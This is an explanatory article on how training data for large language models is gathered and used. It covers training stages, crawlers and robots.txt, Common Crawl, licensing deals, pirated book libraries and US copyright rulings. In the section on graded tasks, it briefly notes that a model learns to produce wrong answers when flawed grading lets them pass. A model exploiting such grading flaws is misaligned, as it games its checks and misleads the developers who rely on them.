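# How training data for large language models is collected, curated and labelled

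## What is training data, and does a model gather it by itself?

Training data is the material from which developers build a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of it is ordinary text, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. A much smaller part is examples prepared specifically for training, such as a question with a good answer, or two answers marked to show which is better. Training software adjusts the model so that its output fits this material more closely.

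A team of developers decides what goes into every corpus (a collection of documents prepared for training). The model does not select its training data, and a chatbot does not normally keep learning from the web pages it opens. A popular account, which is partly true, leaves out the developers and describes an AI system that roams the internet by itself, learning from whatever it finds, perhaps even while people are talking to it.

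### What people believe

It is hard to say how many people hold the popular account, because pollsters have mostly asked about related ideas. The most useful survey is from August 2025, when the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research questioned 2,301 American adults (margin of error 3.2 percentage points). Their own analysis covered attitudes to AI, but they also released the full data, and Punya Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports the answers to two questions about how the systems work.

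| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How did AI learn to write? | It "read huge amounts of text from books, websites, and articles" | 39% |
| | "Programmers wrote down rules for how to write" | 33% |
| | "People typed in answers to millions of questions" | 23% |
| What does AI do when someone asks it a question? | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | It guesses which words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% |
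| | It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | A human in the background writes the answer | 6% |

Mishra counts the 39% and the 28% as correct and everyone else as wrong. Regular users of AI did no better on the second question, with 27% choosing word-guessing and 44% choosing the database.

That scoring is a little harsh. People do write answers for models to imitate, though these aren't the main source of what a model knows, and many chatbots can now look things up. The scoring is also lenient on the first question, because the correct answer doesn't say who picked the books and websites. Respondents who imagine a program browsing the web on its own initiative would have chosen that answer too, so the 39% includes an unknown number of people who hold this popular view.

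Other surveys find the public divided about how much these systems do unprompted. In *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 US adults in October 2025 whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Among respondents, 41.5% agreed at least somewhat, a third disagreed, and a quarter took neither side. Most (67.6%) rejected the claim that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up, and fewer than 9% accepted it.

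Familiarity with AI does not seem to improve people's understanding of it much. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults, drawn from an online panel rather than a random sample. In the survey, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents also marked 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate and got 48% right on average, about what guessing would give on a two-way choice. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, and the average score was 49%.

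*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) offers some behavioural evidence as well, drawn from what people typed to chatbots when they wanted help with code. The most common likely misconception, found in 221 conversations, was that the model could open a link or otherwise reach the live internet when it could not. Some users also asked for the "latest" version of a software library, as if the model's knowledge had been updated since its training.

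Such misconceptions may be easy to correct. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), students explained before and after a lesson why language models sometimes produce false or strange text. Mentions of misconceptions fell from 37 to 10 across 162 pairs of answers. The count includes the idea that the model "searches the web", but also unrelated errors, such as the idea that it mistranslates from English into Finnish. Science fiction is not an obvious source of these misconceptions. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29% of US adults named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind when AI was mentioned, while 8% named robots or science fiction.

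### Tokens, weights and prediction

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text a little shorter, on average, than an English word. Common words are usually one token each, though a rare word may be split into three or four. The model is a fixed formula with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a sequence of tokens, the formula returns a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, the software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the formula again.

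Training sets the weights. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The dough rises because the yeast produces carbon dioxide", and the model has received everything up to and including "produces". It might give "carbon" a probability of 0.6. The training software then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. Here the penalty is about 0.5. If the model had given "carbon" a probability of only 0.01, the penalty would have been about 4.6. The software works out which small change to each weight would lower the penalty, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch of text. The average of this penalty over a corpus is called the cross-entropy, and training normally aims to make it small.

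A model learns that yeast gives off gas, without anyone telling it, because the fact makes text about baking easier to predict. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the result of training as "not a table of canned completions" but an approximation of how language tends to continue in a given context. Models can reproduce some passages of their training data word for word, but the weights contain no folder of documents to search, which is what the 45% who chose the database had in mind.

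### The stages of training and their records

Developers train a model in stages, and the data changes with each stage. A good example is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that publishes its data along with its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the amount of data used in each stage.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The team assembled a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, drew a mix of about 6 trillion from it, and trained the model to predict that mix one token at a time. Midtraining followed, using 100 billion tokens (less than 2% of the pretraining amount) with more mathematics, code and question answering. A further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the size of the model, trained it to handle long documents.

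The result at this point is a base model, which continues text. If it is given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using demonstrations (prompts with example answers to imitate), preference labels (judgments of which of two answers is better) and graded tasks. Training the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, took about 47 days up to the end of the long-document stage and about 9 days for post-training, on a cluster of up to 1,024 specialised chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour.

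The records used at these stages look quite different from one another. All four below are invented.

| Record | Main stage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Pretraining | "Day three. The starter smells sour and has doubled in size. Feed it 50 grams of flour and 50 grams of water, then leave it near the stove." |
| Demonstration | Post-training | The request "Why did my bread not rise?" with an answer to imitate: "The yeast was probably dead. Stir some into warm water with a little sugar. If no foam appears within ten minutes, buy fresh yeast." |
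| Preference pair | Post-training | The same request with two answers. Answer A: "Your yeast may be dead. Test it in warm sugar water." Answer B: "Bread can fail for many reasons." Label: A is better. |
| Graded task | Post-training | The problem "A dough has 500 grams of flour and 65% of that weight in water. How much water is that?" with the solution, 325 grams, and a short program that checks the model's final number against it. |

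The model learns from a document by predicting its text. It learns from a demonstration in much the same way, except that the penalty usually counts only the answer's tokens. With a preference pair, the developers use the label to make answers like A more probable and answers like B less so. Unlike the others, a graded task contains no prose to imitate, so the model writes many attempts, the checker scores them, and the software shifts the weights towards whatever led to correct ones.

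The stages are less distinct than they look in the table. The Olmo team put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training. It also made an experimental version, called RL-Zero, by training the base model directly on graded tasks. Lin stresses that the demonstrations and preferences used in post-training change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so there is no separate, neutral model underneath the assistant.

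### Who chooses, and when the choice closes

At the start of pretraining, a model's weights are random numbers, so it cannot tell an encyclopedia article from an advertisement or search for either. People have to select its training data, and the Olmo 3 documentation shows how many decisions this involves. The team trained small models to compare options with less compute. It tested individual sources separately and then whole candidate mixes, partly to see how well the resulting model would respond to post-training. It also decided which good documents to repeat in the training data.

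Developers choose the data for a training run before it starts. They may change the data mix between stages or stop a run that is going badly, but the model does not add pages to its own corpus during training. When training ends, the developers freeze the weights, so the model still has the same weights a year after release unless the company trains and ships a new version.

This is why models have a knowledge cutoff, a date after which their training text contains nothing. The cutoff falls some time before release because the team still has to clean the text, train on it and test the result. Coverage thins out as the cutoff approaches because people go on writing about an event for years, so a corpus that ends in June holds a lot about the previous summer and little about May. A late training stage may also use newer material than pretraining did, which can leave a model with some knowledge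 of recent events, though less than it has of earlier ones.

A training cutoff limits what is in a model's weights, but a chatbot may still be able to look up newer information. Lin criticises two academic publishers, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, for guidance that treats incomplete knowledge as simply a consequence of the training date. Whether the knowledge is incomplete depends on whether the system can retrieve current sources and whether anyone checks them.

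### Looking something up while answering

Retrieval happens outside the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the language model from its harness, the ordinary code around it that calls outside tools and keeps track of the task. Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Lisbon. The model, which has been trained to use tools, outputs a search request as text in an agreed format. The harness recognises the format, runs the search, downloads a page and adds its text to the context, the sequence of tokens the model uses to predict the next one. The model then continues from this longer context and includes the forecast in its answer.

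That process does not change the weights. If the user asks again in a new conversation with search switched off, the model no longer has the forecast. Some products keep notes about a user between conversations, but the harness stores these in a separate file and pastes them back in when they seem relevant. Lin calls the three places parametric memory (the weights), contextual memory (the current text) and external memory (files, databases and logs). Van Duijn and colleagues describe a growing role for learning at the moment of use. This learning mostly relies on the context and the notes, so a chatbot can get better at a task over an afternoon without any change to its weights.

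*Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about chatbots, notes on one of its cards that the answer a model generates by predicting words may differ from the answer it would find through a browser. A chatbot that opens a page may still describe it wrongly, because the page only changes the probabilities of the next token.

### Three kinds of bot

Website owners can see the difference between training and retrieval in their server logs, where a single AI company may appear under several names, such as OpenAI's three. GPTBot is a crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically by following links, and the pages it collects may go into training data. OAI-SearchBot visits pages so that ChatGPT's search feature can find and link to them. ChatGPT-User fetches a particular page when a ChatGPT user's request calls for it. Anthropic divides the work the same way among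 ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User.

When ChatGPT-User visits a page, a person has probably just asked a question, and the page's text will be used in one answer within seconds. GPTBot collects pages without any such request, as raw material for training. A page it collects may reach a model many months later, if it survives cleaning and selection. Because the bots have separate names, a site owner can turn away the training crawler and still admit the search bot, though compliance is voluntary. News reports about "AI scrapers" tend to lump all of this traffic together, which probably reinforces the popular belief that models gather their own training data.

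These bots don't need to be intelligent. A basic crawler keeps a list of addresses, downloads the page at the next one, and adds the links it finds there to the list. People wrote that program and set its starting points and limits.

Text fetched for a user may later become training data through the company's logs, which may keep it along with the conversation. Lin's diagram of a deployed system marks logs as something developers may reuse for future training. The company would have to decide to reuse them and then do a new training run.

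### What the popular account gets right

Crawling is automatic, and crawled web pages supply most of the tokens in pretraining. People choose the sources, rules, thresholds and proportions, and they look at samples and test results. Reading the whole Olmo 3 pretraining mix at an ordinary speed, day and night, would take one person more than thirty thousand years. A team that uses a large corpus has probably never read most of its documents.

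Other models now also do much of the work between the crawl and the training run. Small models score web pages so that developers can drop the poor ones. Larger models write and rewrite training text. For example, the demonstrations for the Olmo 3 model that reasons at length include synthetic (model-generated) examples with long stretches of worked thinking. These models work at the developers' direction, and the model that filters the data is usually not the one being trained.

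Training on graded tasks is the closest a model comes to teaching itself. The model learns from its own attempts, and nobody needs to have written a full correct solution. Some developers train models to do research this way, and the model may run real searches during training and read the results. But the developers still choose the problems, supply the search tool and decide what counts as a right answer. If a flaw in the grading lets wrong answers pass, the model will learn to produce those too.

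## How is the web crawled, and who can refuse?

Web crawlers need rules for choosing pages and pacing requests. A crawler that only followed links might send thousands of requests to one small site, or spend days in an online calendar whose "next month" link never runs out. Common Crawl, a US non-profit that gives away copies of web pages, documents its rules unusually well. The entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, and it now has about 18 staff and an archive of more than 10 petabytes.

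More than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from filtered pages in Common Crawl's archive. The Mozilla Foundation looked at 47 large language models published between 2019 and 2023 and found that at least 64% of them used such pages.

### How Common Crawl builds an archive

CCBot, the organisation's crawler, works from a database of addresses gathered from earlier crawls, links and sitemaps (lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers). People also supply some of the starting addresses, or seeds. Since December 2024, for example, volunteers have submitted sites in languages other than English.

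The database holds more addresses than one crawl can visit, so the software ranks them, partly by a measure called harmonic centrality. To score a site, the software counts the fewest links needed to reach it from each other site, then adds up the reciprocals of those counts. A site that links to it directly contributes 1, a site three links away contributes 1/3, and a site with no route to it contributes nothing. A national newspaper will therefore usually rank above a hobby page that few sites link to.

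The software then groups the chosen addresses by site and divides them among its servers. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, CCBot waits a few seconds between requests to the same site, slows down if the server reports that it is overloaded, and keeps to a longer delay if the owner sets one. At one page every three seconds, a site with a million pages would take about five weeks. CCBot is fast overall because it visits many sites at once. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a crawl that collected 2.14 billion pages in two weeks, or roughly 1,800 a second.

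Common Crawl publishes each crawl as several sets of files. These are the main ones for August 2026:

| File type | Contents | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| WARC | Each server's full response, including the page's code | 84.78 TiB |
| WAT | Information about each page, including its links | 13.92 TiB |
| WET | Plain text extracted from each page | 5.84 TiB |

A tebibyte (TiB) is about 1.1 trillion bytes. The August pages total 360 TiB uncompressed, or around 185 kilobytes each, and most of that is code for layout and menus. Common Crawl's *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) shows the label on one WARC record, for its own home page. The label gives the page's web address, the time of the visit to the second, the server's network address, the length of the response and a checksum for detecting changes. Developers can use the ready-made WET text or, as the Olmo 3 team did, extract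 the text from the WARC files.

### A sample of the web

The August pages came from 40.2 million hosts, an average of 53 pages each. A host is roughly a website, though large sites may use several. About a third of the addresses were new to Common Crawl. Monthly totals vary. Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 2.61 billion pages from 47 million hosts. More sites refusing CCBot could cause a fall like that, but so could a change in the crawler's settings.

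One month's archive also contains only part of what Common Crawl holds. As Common Crawl (2026) explains in *Measuring Crawled Coverage of a Website in Common Crawl*, CCBot returns less and less often to pages that rarely change, so an old article may be missing from August's files but present in an earlier set. Developers usually combine many crawls. The Olmo 3 team began with 104, which contained 252.6 billion documents, a large share of them duplicates.

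Even all the crawls together cover far less than the whole internet. A crawler without an account can't read private messages or pages behind a login. The public part has no definite size, because many sites generate pages on request. In *CC as % of the web?* (2025), a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, Tim Allison asked what share of the open web the archive covers, and Henry Thompson replied that it was "0%, to quite a few decimal places".

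Coverage is easier to estimate for a limited part of the web. In *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) used 15 crawls of German university websites. They assumed that each crawl captures a random fraction c of the available pages and that a fraction α of pages survives from one year to the next. A page from one crawl has a chance α^t of still existing t years later and, if it does, a chance c of being captured again, so the expected overlap between the two crawls is c × α^t. Fitting this formula to the real overlaps gave c = 0.46 and α = 0.73, which means each crawl captured 46% of the pages within its reach and 27% of addresses disappeared each year. The 46% may be too high, since a crawler that keeps returning to the same well-linked pages will produce more overlap than random sampling would.

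### The laboratories' own crawlers

AI companies also run their own crawlers. These include OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, Meta's Meta-ExternalAgent and Bytespider from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The companies publish little about what these bots collect, but website owners can count their visits. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) analysed the logs of 36 websites at Duke University over 40 days in early 2025. Meta's crawler made 12,837 visits, GPTBot 1,225, ClaudeBot 684 and Bytespider 561.

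For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used its crawler, AI2Bot, to collect 238 million unique PDF documents from academic sites and paper repositories, with a cutoff of December 2024. Ai2 says the bot identified itself, followed each site's robots.txt file and did not bypass paywalls. Ai2's *Crawling notice* tells site owners that the content is used to train open language models and gives the name they can use to block the bot. After cleaning, the PDFs made up about 14% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, compared with 76% from general web pages in Common Crawl.

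Common Crawl would have been a poor source for these papers. Until March 2025 it cut off any file after 1 MiB (the limit is now 5 MiB), and a scientific PDF with figures can easily be larger than that.

### What robots.txt does

A site owner who wants to refuse a crawler usually starts with robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of the site. Here is a short invented example:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
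Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first two lines disallow the whole site for GPTBot, and the last two disallow one folder for every other crawler. If the file has a section for a particular crawler, that section replaces the general one for that crawler. If there is no file, crawlers may treat the whole site as open.

The robots.txt convention dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, made it a formal standard in 2022. According to the standard, the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler can download a forbidden page unless its operator has programmed it to obey the file. Some legal scholars argue that ignoring the file can still have legal consequences.

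Only a site's operator can edit its robots.txt file, so a person who writes on a forum or a newspaper's website has no direct say in which crawlers it disallows. The file also has no effect on copies of that person's writing elsewhere.

Most large AI companies use separate bots for training and search, but Google's main crawler, Googlebot, serves both its search engine and its AI products. Google offers a separate name, Google-Extended, for use in robots.txt. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, describe it as a way to control some of the ways Google's generative models use a page. If a site blocks Google-Extended, Googlebot still collects its pages, and the owner can't tell from the server logs how Google uses them.

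### Do crawlers comply?

The evidence on whether AI bots follow robots.txt is mixed, partly because researchers have tested different sets of bots. In one small study that Kim and colleagues cite, seven AI bots visited the test site. Six followed robots.txt, as their operators had promised. The seventh, Bytespider, did not follow it, and its operator had made no such promise.

Kim and colleagues' own study was much larger, covering 130 bots that identified themselves. They posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt on one busy site, each for two weeks. Compliance fell as the rules got stricter. Bots that analyse sites for search-engine marketing complied most, followed by AI assistants and AI data scrapers, while search-engine crawlers were among the least compliant. Some types of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

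This doesn't show that the main training crawlers routinely break the rules. The experiment used a single university site, and some of the apparent violations came from impostors, since any program can call itself GPTBot. These studies can also undercount violations. A scraper that poses as an ordinary browser never appears among the named bots, so the studies tend to miss the operators who try hardest to avoid being refused. I would trust robots.txt to turn away most well-known training crawlers, but few other scrapers.

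### How many sites refuse

Refusals rose quickly after ChatGPT appeared. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of websites that supply widely used training corpora. In April 2023, almost none restricted AI crawlers. A year later, restrictions covered more than 5% of the tokens in those corpora and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites, according to the summary in *terms.txt* (2026).

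Longpre and colleagues warned that such restrictions could lower the quality of open training data, but the damage to models looks small so far. Common Crawl cites 2025 research in which leaving out pages from sites that had opted out made almost no difference to a model's general knowledge, probably because other sites cover the same facts. That result is weaker evidence about specialised subjects, where a few publishers may hold most of the good text.

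*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. Developers whose crawlers follow robots.txt could therefore lose more reputable journalism than misinformation, unless they license the journalism or filter out the misinformation.

Young software companies mostly leave the door open. Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 startup websites on 7 October 2026. Only 18 (3.2%) blocked a training crawler and three blocked an AI search crawler, while 467 didn't mention AI crawlers at all. GPTBot appeared by name in 98 files, yet only 11 sites blocked it, so most of the companies that named it were letting it in. These sites exist to attract customers, and their owners have little reason to hide. (The researchers' own company sells measurements of how visible businesses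 are in AI answers.)

### Blocking at the network

Site owners can block a crawler's connection as well as ask it to stay away. Cloudflare, whose network sits between more than 20% of websites and their visitors, can reject a bot before it reaches the site. Since July 2025, it has blocked AI training crawlers by default on domains new to its service. A network can detect bots that give a false name by checking the name against the bot's network address, and Common Crawl publishes CCBot's addresses for this purpose. Scrapers that hide their identity and keep changing addresses are harder to stop.

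Cloudflare's position also lets it observe crawler traffic across many sites. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. A separate category, crawlers that combine training with search or other uses, made up more than 36%. These percentages cover only requests whose purpose Cloudflare could identify. They don't measure how much text anyone collected, because a crawler may fetch the same page many times. Cloudflare sells blocking and licensing tools, so it benefits if site owners worry about AI crawlers. Its traffic counts are still useful, but its claim that blocking has given publishers leverage to win better deals needs independent evidence.

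A site can also charge crawlers for access. In paid crawling, the network that delivers the site's pages responds to a crawler's request with a price, and sends the page if the crawler's operator agrees to pay. Cloudflare began testing such a service in 2025. Paid crawling depends on effective blocking, because a company that can take the page for free has little reason to pay.

### A standard for stating preferences

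Robots.txt controls which pages a crawler may fetch, but it has no standard way to allow a page to be indexed for search while refusing its use for training. An IETF working group is trying to agree on a vocabulary for such preferences. According to its notes, the group isn't designing any means of enforcement, so compliance would remain voluntary.

The group failed to reach consensus on an earlier draft and was "back to square one", according to the IETF (2025) summary of its November 2025 meeting. Members disagreed about basic terms, including "search" and "foundation model production". These definitions matter commercially because a publisher may want to count a search engine's AI summary of a page as AI use, while the search company may want to count it as search. *AI Preference Vocabulary*, the August 2026 draft by Keller and Thomson (2026), still carries a warning that its contents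 do not reflect consensus.

Cloudflare has introduced its own version, a line in robots.txt called Content-Signal, with separate settings for search, AI input and AI training. Mehri and colleagues found it on 26 of the 569 sites they examined.

### The dispute over Common Crawl

Refusal is harder still when the text is already in an archive. In November 2025 The Atlantic published Alex Reisner's *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*, which accused Common Crawl of supplying AI companies with journalism that publishers meant only for subscribers, and of lying to publishers about its activities. Common Crawl replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the article made "several false and misleading claims", and it denied lying.

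Crawlers can collect paywalled text without breaking into an account. Some news sites send the full article to every visitor and rely on code in the browser to hide it from people who haven't paid. A crawler that saves the server's response without running that code saves the whole article. Common Crawl can therefore follow robots.txt and still hold text that a publisher thought was behind a paywall.

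The charge of lying depends on what the foundation told publishers about their requests, and it is harder to settle from public documents. Before the article appeared, Common Crawl had begun publishing a list of the legal opt-out requests it had received. But listing a request doesn't mean the content was deleted, and the foundation describes its WARC files as "immutable once written". A publisher that blocks CCBot today can prevent new captures, but its older articles may remain in past crawls. Even if Common Crawl removed them, developers who had already downloaded the files would still have copies.

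## Which sources are licensed, bought or disputed?

Developers also want text that web crawlers have difficulty reaching or can't reach at all, such as newspaper archives, whole books and journal articles. They license some of it from the owners, and buy some in print and scan it. They have also downloaded millions of books from pirate sites, which led to the largest copyright settlement in history. A smaller supply of text is free for anyone to reuse.

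### Licensing deals

A licence can cover training, live display or both. Under a display licence, the chatbot's software fetches current articles and summarises or quotes them in answers, usually with a link. The publisher can stop this by cutting off access. Training is harder to undo, because the text has already affected the model's weights by the time the contract ends.

| Seller | Buyer | Announced | Price | Use |
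|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | OpenAI | July 2023 | Not published | Training, on part of the archive |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | December 2023 | Not published | Both |
| Reddit | Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year | Both |
| Informa (owner of Taylor & Francis) | Microsoft | May 2024 | At least $10 million at the start | Training |
| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years | Both |
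| HarperCollins | Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years | Training |
| Associated Press | Google | January 2025 | Not published | Live display in Gemini |
| New York Times | Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Both |

Most of these prices come from press reports. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported the News Corp and New York Times figures, and Reuters reported Reddit's. Informa disclosed its figure to investors. The News Corp total includes both cash and credits for using OpenAI's products.

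The money doesn't always reach the people who wrote the text. HarperCollins asked each author for permission and offered them half of the $5,000, but some Taylor & Francis authors complained that they learned of the Microsoft deal only after their publisher had signed it. Reddit valued its data licences at $203 million over two to three years in the filing for its 2024 stock-market listing. Its users get no share. Forum posts are valuable because they contain questions with several competing answers, often ranked by other users' votes.

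### The Pile and the pirate libraries

Books are useful for training because they contain long, edited prose. For years, the easiest way to get them in bulk was to download them from pirate libraries such as Library Genesis (LibGen), which offer millions of books and papers without the copyright owners' permission.

Pirated books entered openly published corpora through The Pile, a collection of 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources. EleutherAI, then a volunteer research group, released it in December 2020, and many developers of open models trained on it. One source was Books3, a set of about 197,000 books that the programmer Shawn Presser had gathered from Bibliotik, a private pirate site. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on two book collections without saying what was in them, and Presser wanted independent researchers to have a comparable collection.

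Meta's 2023 paper on its first Llama model listed Books3 among the training data, and writers soon cited this in court. The main host of Books3 took it down in 2023 after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, but by then other people had copies.

### How Anthropic acquired its books

Judge William Alsup's ruling of 23 June 2025 in *Bartz v. Anthropic* is the best record of how a closed laboratory got its books. Anthropic downloaded Books3 in early 2021, at least five million copies of books from LibGen that June, and at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. Many of these were duplicates.

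In early 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain books. Turvey briefly approached publishers about licences, but Anthropic instead bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Three authors, led by the thriller writer Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use (a legal exception explained below). Scanning books the company had bought was also fair use, he ruled, because it replaced each paper copy with a digital one that the company didn't pass on. But he did not excuse Anthropic for downloading pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library, even though it later bought some of the same books.

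That left a trial over the pirated copies. Courts can award from $750 a work for ordinary infringement up to $150,000 if it was wilful. For the 482,460 books that the parties eventually listed, damages could have ranged from $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

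Under the settlement described in the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), authors and publishers give up only their claims about Anthropic acquiring and copying the listed books up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over Claude's outputs and the company's future conduct. Anthropic must destroy the files it took from the two pirate libraries and any copies made from them.

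The Anthropic settlement will pay about $3,127 for each claimed book, close to the usual figure of $3,000. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, that is the result of dividing the roughly $1.378 billion left after lawyers' fees and costs among 440,490 claimed books. Where a publishing contract is still in force, the publisher normally takes half. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the settlement list, stands to receive about $21 million. Authors whose books had no US copyright registration get nothing, although their books may have been in the same downloads.

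Several parties appealed in August 2026. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* describes a challenge by two law firms that the judge had left out of the fee award. Another firm also appealed over fees. A class member appealed too, objecting to the registration rule and the size of the payouts. Her appeal had more potential to delay payment, but the court told her to refile it in the proper form. By November, the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website listed the first payments, about 70% of each award, for the week of November 23. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that this money arrived, at $2,203.56 a book.

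It is less clear what Anthropic did with the pirated files. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books used to train* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the company used them to train Claude. Anthropic told the court that no part of the LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror datasets was in the training corpus of any language model it released commercially. That statement doesn't cover unreleased research models or Books3.

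The settlement compensates owners for piracy, so it is a poor guide to the price of training data. HarperCollins was already getting $5,000 a book for a three-year licence. But under Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic could have bought a used copy of the same book for a few dollars, scanned it and trained on it without owing the author anything.

### The US fair use test

Fair use lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from a technology trade group that supports OpenAI in court, lists the four factors that US law tells judges to consider. In plain words, a judge asks:

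1. What was the copying for, and was it commercial?
2. What kind of work was it? (A novel gets more protection than a list of facts.)
3. How much of the work did the user take?
4. What does the use do to the market for the work, or to its value?

On the first question, judges look for a "transformative" use that adds something new or serves a different purpose, as a parody of a song does but a pirated recording of it doesn't. Judges have no formula for combining the answers.

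AI developers usually copy whole works, which tends to count against them on the third question, although a court may accept full copying if a legitimate purpose requires it. Most of the argument is about purpose and market effect, on which three rulings differ considerably.

| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court and date | California district court, June 2025 | California district court, June 2025 | Third Circuit appeals court, September 2026 |
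| System | Claude, a chatbot | Llama, a family of language models | A search tool that quoted court opinions |
| Was training transformative? | Yes, "exceedingly" | Yes, highly | "Minimally" at best |
| Market harm | None that the law recognises | Possible, but the authors didn't prove it | Ross set out to replace the original product |
| Result | Training was fair; the pirated library was not | Training was fair on the evidence in this case | Training was not fair |

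### Would a flood of machine-written books count as harm?

Alsup and Vince Chhabria, the judge in *Kadrey*, ruled for the AI companies within two days of each other but disagreed about competition. They differed over what should happen if a model trained on romance novels helps people write thousands of new ones, none of which copies any particular book, and human authors sell fewer as a result. Neither case depended on Claude or Llama reproducing the authors' books.

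Lawyers use the term "market dilution" for the harm done when a model's output competes with the books it was trained on. Alsup thought copyright law didn't cover this harm. He compared the complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well, since those children may also grow up to write competing books. Chhabria found the comparison unconvincing because a model can produce competing works at a scale no pupil could match. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) reports that Chhabria said it "can't be right" that developers may copy books to build such a machine merely because its output doesn't infringe.

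Meta won anyway because, in Chhabria's view, the 13 authors "made the wrong arguments" and produced almost no evidence of dilution. Chhabria had not certified their proposed class when he ruled, so the decision binds only those 13, and other authors can still sue Meta with a better-prepared case.

Critics of dilution say it stretches copyright too far. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor whom Jahner interviewed, argues that courts have historically worried about competition from works substantially similar to the original. A crime novelist can't sue someone for writing another crime novel. But the fourth factor covers the effect of the use on the market, and it isn't limited to the effect of near-copies. Chhabria's approach also makes the outcome depend on sales data, which will probably differ a good deal between, say, travel guides and literary fiction.

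### What Thomson Reuters v. Ross decided

Only one of the three rulings came from an appeals court, and it concerned a much simpler system that generated no text of its own. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that took a lawyer's question in ordinary English and returned passages from opinions.

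In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how contractors prepared the training data by writing about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages, which the contractors labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. To save effort, they turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions. The passage marked "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The lower court compared the texts and found that the contractors had copied 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could deny the copying.

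Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to the public court opinions to deserve copyright, and that it had used them only to train a program. The appeals court rejected both arguments. It found the headnotes original enough because editors choose which legal point to cover and how to word it. On fair use, the court treated training as an intermediate step towards a product that served the same purpose as Westlaw, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Ross had advertised itself as a competitor to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to Ross.

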